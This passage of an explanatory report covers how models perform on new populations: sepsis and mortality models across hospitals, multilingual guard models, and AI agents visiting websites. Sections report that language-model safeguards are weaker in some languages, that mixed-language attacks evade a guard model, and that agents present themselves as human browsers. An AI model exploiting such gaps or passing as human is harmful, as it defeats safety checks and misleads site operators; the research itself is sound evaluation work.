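If p, the share of patients who have sepsis, is 2.2%, as at MetroHealth, then 220 of 10,000 patients have it. A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and Emory's specificity of 0.94 would catch 132 of them. It would also flag 6% of the other 9,780 patients, or about 587 people. About 18% of the 719 alerts would be correct.

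At a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, as in Oregon, the same model catches 426 of 710 septic patients and wrongly flags about 557 of the other 9,290, so about 43% of its alerts there are correct. The first hospital did not receive a worse model, though its nurses might reasonably stop trusting the alerts.

Oregon's actual positive predictive value was 26%, not the 43% in the example. Its specificity was 0.88, so patients without sepsis triggered alerts at twice the rate assumed there. Michigan had more sepsis than Emory, but its positive predictive value was only about half as high, again because a larger share of patients without sepsis triggered alerts. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, who trigger more false alarms, and these can cancel the benefit of the higher sepsis rate. An adopting hospital therefore cannot work out how useful its alerts will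 be from its sepsis rate and the developer's specificity alone.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Hospitals can record deaths in much the same way, whereas deciding who had sepsis takes judgement. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model that predicts deaths transfers between five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto. Their data covered 143,049 general medicine patients between 2010 and 2020. Once a day, the model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

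Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community hospitals, but not the other way round. A monitor that compares a model's outputs on old and new patients detected a shift only when the model moved from community to academic hospitals. After that move, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms, fell by 0.26.

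Subasri and colleagues suggest that nursing homes may be part of the reason. The academic hospitals had 2.35 times as many encounters overall but only 1.33 times as many with patients from nursing homes, so these patients' share of encounters was about 1.8 times as large at the community hospitals. The amount and variety of training data may also matter, since the academic models were trained on data from more patients at more hospitals. The study does not separate these explanations, and a model from one small academic hospital might not transfer as well.

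Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the results varied too much for the difference between the two gains to mean much. More data did not always help, since a model fine-tuned on increasing amounts of community data got steadily worse at the academic hospitals.

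Fine-tuning by hospital type improved performance at six of the seven hospitals. The seventh, an academic hospital, got the best results when data from one other academic hospital was left out. The two hospitals differed most in their share of patients from a diagnostic group made up mainly of people receiving palliative care, and the model was least accurate for this group. Pooling data from hospitals of the same type can therefore reduce performance if they treat different patients.

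The pandemic affected the Toronto data less than the sepsis alerts at Michigan. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the pandemic as a single period. When they used a two-week moving window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, which shows that comparing longer periods can hide a brief disruption.

Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift also worked better than leaving it unchanged. The paper gives the improvement in AUROC during the pandemic as 0.44, which is almost certainly a misprint. The model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups the paper describes. Even if updating had raised it to 0.87, a gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The result supports updating, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

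### Laboratories, equipment and testing habits

The Toronto study also shows that a hospital's testing habits can affect a model's performance. One hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, one for BNP, a sign of heart strain, and one for D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. For patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12. After the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A model can learn from whether a doctor ordered a test as well as from the result, so its predictions can be less accurate at a hospital that orders the test for different reasons.

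New equipment does not always cause a detectable shift. When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, the monitor detected none. The change may have mattered little to a model with 91 inputs, but the monitor, which did not use labels, could also have missed a concept shift.

The kidney ultrasound model discussed earlier failed because of a new image format. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* gives an example from genetics, where laboratories use different sequencing machines. Such problems can be easier to fix than differences between patients, since they may need only a conversion step and no new training data. They are also easy to mistake for patient differences, because a new hospital usually brings both.

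### How much do other hospital models lose?

*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies that developed models for intensive care. Only 14 tested their models on outside data, and the drop in performance varied widely. One model's AUROC fell from 0.902 on its own data to 0.889 on outside data. Another model's fell from 0.799 to 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on a second, so a single external test would have given an incomplete picture. A third model's fell from 0.787 to 0.656.

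One model's AUROC appeared to improve, from 0.940 to 0.951. But the review also lists a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000 for that model, which would require an AUROC of practically 1, so at least one of these figures must describe something else. The 14 studies may also be unrepresentative, because researchers have less reason to publish a model that failed its outside test.

### Employers and universities

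Outside medicine, hiring models have transferred badly. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) used data from an AI hiring platform to predict whether people would still be in a job after 90 days. The researchers trained a model for each of three firms and tested it on applications to the other two. All six AUROCs were between 0.473 and 0.514, and the only one that differed clearly from chance was slightly worse than chance. The models were therefore no use for predicting retention at another firm, but these results alone don't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer, because the models may also have been weak at their own firms.

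Universities have had better results. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) notes that models predicting whether students will drop out in their first year typically have an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9, but that few researchers had tested them across institutions. It tested such models with data from four US universities. According to *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026), averaging predictions from several universities' models worked as well as training a model locally.

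One task may depend more on the institution than the other. Poor grades are a warning sign at most universities, but how long an employee stays may depend more on a particular firm's pay, hours and managers. Averaging the universities' models can also cancel out some of their peculiarities, whereas the hiring study applied one firm's model at a time.

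## What happens when people arrive speaking new languages?

A model can work well for people whose language was rare in its training data, because much of what it learns from one language carries over to others. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It works better for some languages, tasks and ways of writing than for others.

### How one language helps with another

Many of a language model's tokens are parts of words, and related languages share many tokens. Spanish and Galician, for example, both use the word "información", so what a model learns about the word from Spanish pages also applies to Galician.

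Transfer also works between languages with different scripts. A model trained on many languages represents each sentence as a vector, and tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A classifier that has learned from Hindi examples which vectors indicate a dangerous request can therefore recognise many of the same requests in Assamese.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) tested whether guard models work in languages they weren't trained on. Guard models are classifiers that label requests to a language model, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. The paper used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe texts and most of the texts it flags are unsafe (100 is perfect). On Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the Hindi-trained classifier scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained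 one, 86.1 to 85.6.

To cover 100 languages, Bansal and Mishra started with XLM-R, a model trained on unlabelled text in all of them. They translated one set of prompts into every language, averaged XLM-R's vectors for the prompts in each language, and grouped the languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they chose one or two languages with plentiful data, 13 in total, and trained the classifier on safety examples translated into those 13. The table shows the classifier's average F1 on six test sets in English, which is one of the 13, and in 11 languages left out of this training.

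| Language | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Slovenian | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| Galician | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| Marathi | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Georgian | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Sinhala | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Afrikaans | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Hausa | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Pashto | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| Icelandic | 78.5 | 82.6 |

The larger version scored within four points of English in all 11 languages. But XLM-R's pretraining had already included text in all of them, so only the safety training left them out. The scores are also a poor measure of false alarms, because some of the test sets, such as StrongReject, contain only harmful requests. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on those sets.

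The choice of cluster mattered less than the method's design suggests. On Indic languages, a classifier trained only on Chinese scored 82.7, compared with 86.3 for one trained on Hindi. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained classifier beat the Hindi-trained one by less than a point. Comparing the 13 chosen languages with 13 random ones would show how much the clusters help.

Icelandic did worst in the larger version, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. Bansal and Mishra attribute this to its complex word forms. The noun for "horse" has more than a dozen forms, and if most of them were rare in a tokeniser's training data, it may split them into short fragments that carry little meaning.

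Sentences that mix languages also cause problems. The guard model DuoGuard scored 53.1 on a set of attacks written this way, compared with an average of 73.2 on the six English test sets. CREST's larger version scored 92.5 on the same attacks, so the weakness is avoidable. But the set contains only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a guard model wrongly flags harmless mixed-language messages.

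### Text is catching up faster than speech

On multiple-choice questions, the best models now do almost as well in some low-resource languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares Claude models on Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test available in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.8% of its English score in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 98.1%, 94.0% and 87.0% in the same languages. A company that switches to a cheaper model may barely affect its Spanish-speaking users while making the service noticeably worse for Yoruba speakers. An earlier version of the page reported at most 80.3% for Yoruba, though on a different translation of the questions.

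Translation is harder than choosing an answer. On the hard part of *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 in Maltese but 0.62 in Fijian. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate a text through several languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 with high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. Scores can drop a lot even in widely spoken languages when the model has to act as well as answer. On one measure in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English and between 36.9 and 38.3 in Spanish, German, French and Italian.

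Differences are larger in speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 publicly available models on 39 African languages. The best model had a median error rate of about a third, while Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had a median error rate of 98%. These figures may be too low, because some test recordings could have been in the models' training data.

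Extra training data does not always solve the problem quickly. In *Nufo*, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers. The better of their two main models still had an error rate of 38% after fine-tuning on this collection.

The kind of recording matters as much as the language. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected spontaneous speech from YouTube for *GigaSpeechBench*. The table compares the word error rate of Google's Chirp 3 on these recordings with its rate on FLEURS, a common test in which people read sentences aloud.

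| Language | Read sentences (%) | Spontaneous speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Indonesian | 3.4 | 20.0 |
| Malay | 3.9 | 29.0 |
| Filipino | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Arabic (Egypt) | 14.2 | 42.7 |

Speech recognition makes many more errors on conversational Malay than on conversational Thai, though a developer who had tested only sentences read aloud would expect fewer. Part of the increase from read to conversational speech comes from background noise and overlapping voices, which would raise the error rate in English too.

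### Are safeguards weaker in some languages?

In 2023, researchers including Yong, Menghini and Bach found that language models had weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. More recent results are mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 prompts from the MultiJail collection, 10 times in each of 10 languages, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

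A simple count of unsafe responses mixes several causes. The model may be careless in general, the prompt may be hard to handle in any language, or the language may make every prompt harder. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used an item response model, a method that exam boards use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of the questions. In this study, the language models take the place of the pupils, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

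P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language, which is the same for every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 1, θ is 1 and β is −1. The difference between safety and difficulty is then 2, and the model responds safely 88% of the time. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the rate of safe responses falls to 82%. If slang that the model does not recognise in that language adds another 1.5 to a prompt's difficulty, the difference is 0 and the model responds safely only half the time.

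The responses alone cannot determine all these numbers, because raising γ by one point and lowering τ by one point for every prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They tested this method on simulated data in which half the prompts had a language-specific difficulty. When some of those prompts were harder and others easier, in the proportions estimated from the real data, they made up 27% of the chosen 40. When all of them were harder, they made up 60%, which is worse than choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore unreliable if a language makes many prompts harder by different amounts.

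The main result does not depend on that split. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 versions of Grok, all four versions of DeepSeek and two of the five versions of Claude. For Grok, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali responses. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. For DeepSeek, the difference between languages matters little in practice because only about 3% of its responses were unsafe overall.

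A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it has not understood the request. GPT-4.1-mini found signs of this in 2.2% of Grok's responses, too few to explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that attacks work best in the language they were written in, which for MultiJail was English. The pattern recurred on a second collection, XSafety, but XSafety also relies on translation, so this explanation remains possible. Most of the models tested were small, fast ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest current models may behave differently.

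Zhang and colleagues also tested whether results in familiar languages can predict results in a new one. When they left out one language at a time, the item response model predicted which responses in that language would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.875. Methods that relied on each language's own past rate did no better than chance. Thus, the models and prompts that lead to unsafe responses in familiar languages mostly do so in a new one. But AUROC measures only ranking, so this result does not show how many unsafe responses speakers of a new language would receive.

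### Harmless text that looks dangerous to a guard model

Some of the prompts in MultiJail are harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing it counts as safe in the study, even though the user gets no help. Guard models also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones, and can do so more often in some languages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI on its own guard models, describes a flaw in an early version. The developers had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

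The developers then paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and translated both into 46 languages. This reduced the problem but did not solve it. The smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. A model five times as large flagged 60.7%, 52.6% and 16.1%, respectively.

Astroware attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% and 30.1% of these two groups' training data. However, the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the smaller model flagged only 22.5% of harmless requests in those languages, so something else must account for most of the difference.

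Dialects can have the same effect as scripts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes earlier research in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled "offensive". Labellers used that label less often once they knew the author's probable dialect. More tweets labelled without that information would therefore have repeated the error.

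Sabadin and colleagues also tested five moderation systems in 11 languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as those that quoted a hateful remark to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives results in five of the languages for two guard models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

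| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed (%) | PolyGuard: harmless flagged (%) | PolyGuard: hateful missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| French | 30.3 | 12.1 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 24.3 | 61.2 | 5.7 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Both models miss far more of the hate directed at Hindi speakers than at speakers of the other languages, even though they raise the fewest false alarms for Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that PolyGuard serves Arabic speakers badly on both measures, but in their own statistical test, the differences in false alarms between languages were no larger than chance would produce. Their evidence that these two models treat speakers of different languages unequally is strong only for missed hate.

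A larger model did not help the worst-served languages much. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and left it at 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers could tell the harmful sentences from the harmless ones, so the task was possible. The test used the guard models outside their intended purpose, which is to screen requests to chatbots. The three researchers have ties to a company that builds moderation systems of the kind they recommend, although they did not test its products.

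Many people write informal Hindi in Latin letters, but HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari. Someone who types Hindi in Latin letters is therefore a newcomer to HaloGuard, even though its training data includes Hindi. Anthropic also advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but a company cannot control which script its customers use.

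### What translated tests leave out

Most languages are largely absent from existing evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages. The quickest way to make such a test is to translate an English one, as Bansal and Mishra did for their six main test sets.

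Translation introduces errors. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A model that gives a harmless answer to the mistranslated question may be counted as unsafe. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so these errors seem to distort a few results badly but have little effect on most.

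An accurately translated prompt can still be a poor test. Of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme results, 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. Somebody planning identity fraud in Thailand is more likely to ask about Thai documents, which a test translated from English would not include.

Translated text also tends to sound unlike the people it is meant to represent. HaloGuard's developers found that language models turn slang and terse messages into polished, formal prose, so they had to instruct the models to keep the original tone. An automatic checker also rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate, and the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

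Bansal and Mishra report that the larger version of CREST averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 on translated tests in the 11 languages left out of training, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected dataset whose safety labels reflect regional norms. On IndicSafe, which also has local labels, it scored 81.8. The absence of translation therefore cannot fully explain the low score on Cultural Kaleidoscope, and the unfamiliar norms may have been as much of a problem as the wording.

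Tests written by native speakers avoid many of these faults but make languages harder to compare, because each language gets different sentences, and some sets may be harder than others. Sabadin and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each system with native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. In French, the native speakers called 55% of the sentences officially labelled harmless hateful, so the guard models matched them there mostly because the people also disagreed with the official labels.

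## What happens when the new users are AI agents?

Websites have long had automated visitors. Crawlers copy pages for search engines, and criminals run scripts that try stolen passwords. An AI agent is also automated, but it may be acting for a paying customer. Models trained only on data from human customers and malicious bots have no examples of such agents, which can behave differently from both.

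### How many agents have arrived?

In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom company's websites. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a report by the security firm Cequence. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents signed in, passed the second login check, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. A browser update exposed the agents because the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as it would if one operator were updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud.

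Most figures on agents come from security vendors, which count traffic on their own customers' websites and sell products for managing it. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counts 17.7 billion requests from AI agents between April and June. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion in the next three months, a rise of 41.5%.

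But DataDome defines "agent" broadly. Two Meta crawlers sent half of the requests in the third quarter. Browsers controlled by agents sent 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but equal to only about 0.2% of the quarter's total. A third of the September requests came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available on 22 September. Even without Muse, traffic from these browsers more than tripled in a month.

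*AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that another security firm, HUMAN, found in October that Muse sent 59% of the agent requests it observed, and that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. Product and search pages received 85% of the requests. Cequence found that reading and comparing also made up 85% of its sample of 281,627 agent visits, while about one visit in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account.

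*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September. By the end of September, 65.2% of its customers had seen agents on protected pages such as logins, registrations and checkouts. These figures exclude any agents that Arkose mistook for people.

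### Detectors that know only humans and bots

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, measured how detectors classify agents when their only categories are human and bot. They trained four classifiers on 5,000 human and simulated bot sessions, using measurements such as how often the mouse moves and how long each click lasts. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser to do tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia.

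A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A transformer did so for 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for 30.0%. On average, the neural network and the transformer gave an agent session a 63% chance of being a bot, so their confidence was limited even when they classified a session as a bot. XGBoost classified every agent as a bot, but it relied on incidental features such as missing scroll events, which Choudhary and colleagues consider brittle.

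Neither label helps a website much. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots. By that count, a site that blocked every agent would turn away more than three legitimate sessions for each one that was not legitimate. The agent Instinct uses techniques common among attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk, but Arkose linked none of them to an attack.

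Choudhary and colleagues then added an "agent" category and trained three types of model on examples of humans, bots and agents. In ten runs each, the models identified every agent session and never labelled a human or a bot as an agent. All 30 runs drew on the same 1,025 agent sessions, so they are not independent tests.

The researchers attribute the original errors to the missing category, but their comparison also changed the training data. The three-category models were trained on agent sessions, and the two-category models were not. The researchers acknowledge that a two-category detector would catch agents if its training data included them as bots. A detector therefore needs examples of agents to recognise them, and a separate category so that the website can treat them differently from bots.

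The perfect score is also weak evidence of how well a detector would separate real agents from real bots. Claude worked through Playwright, software that lets a program control a browser. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that comes from a hand on a mouse, and the classifiers learned to recognise this absence. The researchers had also designed measurements to capture the pauses while a language model generates its next action, but these weren't necessary. The classifiers had learned to detect browser automation, which ordinary bots use too.

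The study used simulated bots, which may have been too easy to tell from agents. The researchers assumed that a scripted bot's pointer would jump suddenly just before 55% of clicks on average, but the pointer never jumped this way in Claude's real sessions. Yet the researchers expect Puppeteer, one of the tools these bots are supposed to use, to leave the same traces as Playwright. Real scripted bots may therefore resemble agents much more closely than the simulated ones did.

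The human data came from a different task, solving visual puzzles (CAPTCHAs), which involved no typing, scrolling or moving between pages. Agents were still perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed the measurements most closely tied to those activities. But people probably move the mouse more when solving a puzzle than when reading an article, so even the remaining measurements could partly reflect the task. Every agent session also came from Claude working through Playwright, so the results may not apply to agents that control a computer in another way.

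In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Xu and Li avoided some of these problems by recording people, working bots and agents on the same three shopping tasks. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks left out of training. This is better evidence that the three groups behave differently, but it comes from only 12 people, six bot set-ups and three agent set-ups. Testing on new tasks also does not show how the classifiers would handle new agents.

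### Do agents have tastes that a recommender can learn?

Recommendation systems assume that users have fairly stable preferences. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tests this assumption on Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026. AI agents post and comment in topic-based forums, and humans can only watch. The data covered 175,021 agents, of which 79,643 had posted or commented at least five times. The researchers trained nine methods on nine weeks of activity and had them predict which new forums each agent would use in the tenth. The table shows each method's recall among its top ten suggestions.

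| Method | What it uses | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Forums that attract the same agents | 2.36 |
| LightGCN | The network of links between agents and forums | 2.36 |
| SASRec | The order in which an agent used forums | 2.32 |
| Popularity | Total activity in each forum | 2.32 |
| BPR-MF | A learned vector for each agent and forum | 1.53 |
| UserKNN | Agents with similar histories | 1.52 |
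| HybridMF | Learned vectors and the content of posts | 1.31 |
| Content-based | Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.56 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.00 |

ItemKNN, which relies on item co-occurrence, performed best overall because it tended to rank the right forums higher. But the differences in recall among the top four methods are small enough to be due to chance. BPR-MF, which represents users the same way as the film recommender described earlier, did clearly worse than ItemKNN and had lower recall than simply suggesting the most popular forums.

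The average agent had used only about two forums, which reveals very little about its preferences. But a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because even among agents with at least 100 posts and comments, BPR-MF's recall was only 0.24%, compared with 0.84% for ItemKNN. Giving more weight to contributions that other agents had upvoted more than doubled recall for popularity and ItemKNN, but barely changed it for BPR-MF.

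About 63% of the active agents had a written description, such as one that presented its agent as "crypto-native". Recommending forums that matched these descriptions had a recall of only 0.11%. The median description was 33 characters long, so the descriptions may have contained too little information even if the agents had lasting interests.

Li and colleagues suggest that agents have weaker individual preferences than people because many agents share the same language models, owners do not have to specify any interests, and agents remember little from one session to the next. The researchers could not test this explanation because they could not see which model or instructions each agent used.

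The results also don't split cleanly between "personal" and "structural" methods. LightGCN learns a vector for each agent, as BPR-MF does, and tied for the highest recall. ItemKNN bases its suggestions on the forums an agent has already used. The study shows that several ways of modelling individual agents failed, but it doesn't show that an agent's history is useless.

The researchers also did not run the same test on people. Sun notes in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) that complex methods often fail to beat well-tuned simple ones for human users too. LightGCN's recall among its top 20 suggestions was 3.2% on Moltbook, close to the 3.3% its developers reported for human users of Amazon's bookshop. A low score alone is therefore not evidence that the users are agents.

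In a further experiment, the researchers trained the methods on four weeks of data and tested them after gaps of one to four weeks. With human users, recommendations usually get worse as the gap grows, because tastes change. On Moltbook, none of the eight methods got systematically worse. But the researchers could include only agents active in both the training and test periods, and the number of these agents fell from 4,677 at the shortest gap to 1,895 at the longest. The agents that remained active may have been unusually consistent. They had been about as active during training as the others, but that does not show that their interests were equally stable.

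Moltbook may also be a poor guide to sites that people and agents share. Its agents write the posts and determine which forums are popular, whereas on a shopping site people largely determine which products are popular. Agents on a shopping site also shop for their owners, so their purchases may reflect their owners' tastes quite closely. A runner's agent will look for running shoes even if it uses the same language model as a gardener's agent.

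On a site used by both people and agents, agents could also affect the recommendations people get. If the system learns from all activity without separating the two groups, agents that mostly follow popularity could obscure what people prefer. Li and colleagues warn of this and suggest that platforms identify agents and leave them out of training. No humans took part in their study, so its data cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

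### Whose intent does an action reveal?

A recommender usually treats a click or a purchase as evidence of what the user wants. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that this breaks down when an agent acts, because outsiders cannot tell whether the agent chose the action itself or followed a hidden instruction. They studied 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days. Their argument rests on three premises:

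- An agent's owner can give it instructions that outsiders cannot see.
- Those instructions can produce any post that the agent might have written on its own.
- The owner gave them before the outsiders began watching.

If an agent posts about gardening at three in the afternoon, it may have picked the topic itself, or its owner may have ordered exactly that post at that time. The text, timing, votes and replies would look the same either way. Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that no classifier, however good, can determine from such data whether a single post was the agent's own idea.

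The assumption that an agent's instructions are secret holds for outsiders on Moltbook, but not everywhere. A company that runs an agent may be able to see its instructions, and a platform could require owners to disclose them. Posts can also hint that an owner was involved. An automatic search found what looked like private details, such as passwords or the owner's identity, in 26.8% of posts. The absence of such details doesn't rule out an owner's involvement.

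The assumption about timing also has an exception. If an agent responds to breaking news faster than its owner could have written an instruction, Zerhoudi and colleagues think it more likely that the agent acted on its own. This is weak evidence, though, because the owner could have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on any news about the subject.

Instructions can plausibly produce any post, but this does not support the whole conclusion, because two possible explanations may not be equally likely. Suppose that owners direct half of all posts, and that 10% of directed posts advertise a product, compared with 1% of the others. An advertisement would then have a 91% chance of being the owner's idea. However, this calculation requires a set of posts whose origin is known, which Zerhoudi and colleagues did not have. Their practical conclusion is therefore sound for Moltbook, although better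 data could allow useful guesses about individual posts.

Human actions do not fully reveal intent either. A toy buyer may be a parent, a teacher or a collector, but shops still learn from these purchases because buyers' different reasons partly average out. Agents could make the problem worse, since a single hidden instruction can produce thousands of actions that skew the data in the same direction.

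Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested how the mix of agents affects a click model, which estimates an item's appeal while accounting for users' tendency to notice items near the top of a page. They trained the model on agents' upvotes and scored the agents on signs of an established account, such as reputation, a verified email address and a proven link to the owner. When data from the bottom 40% of agents replaced half of the training data from the top 40%, the AUROC fell 8.5%, from 0.640 to 0.586. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing.

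This experiment supports the common-sense view that lower-quality data make a worse model. It doesn't test the argument about hidden intent, because the groups differed in account quality, not in whether owners had directed the agents. Low-quality human accounts might do just as much damage. Comparing them with low-quality agent accounts would show whether the harm comes from agents in particular.

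### What can a signature prove?

Websites can't reliably identify agents by the names visitors declare, because those names can be false. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and every attempt failed. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

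A signature is much harder to fake than an agent's name, which anybody can copy. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on a web domain it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature.

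The marketplace could have rejected unsigned visits under the popular agent's name if the agent had signed all its requests. This does not work when an agent signs only some of them. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month. A website that rejected every unsigned request under Muse's name would therefore have turned away most of the genuine ones.

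Even a valid signature shows only which operator's key signed the request. Xu and Li point out that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, so a signature does not prove that a language model took part. They propose checking this with questions about a long, randomly generated report, which should be easy for a language model but not for a simple script. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. A correct answer would be evidence that a language model was involved, but not that it was acting for a genuine customer.

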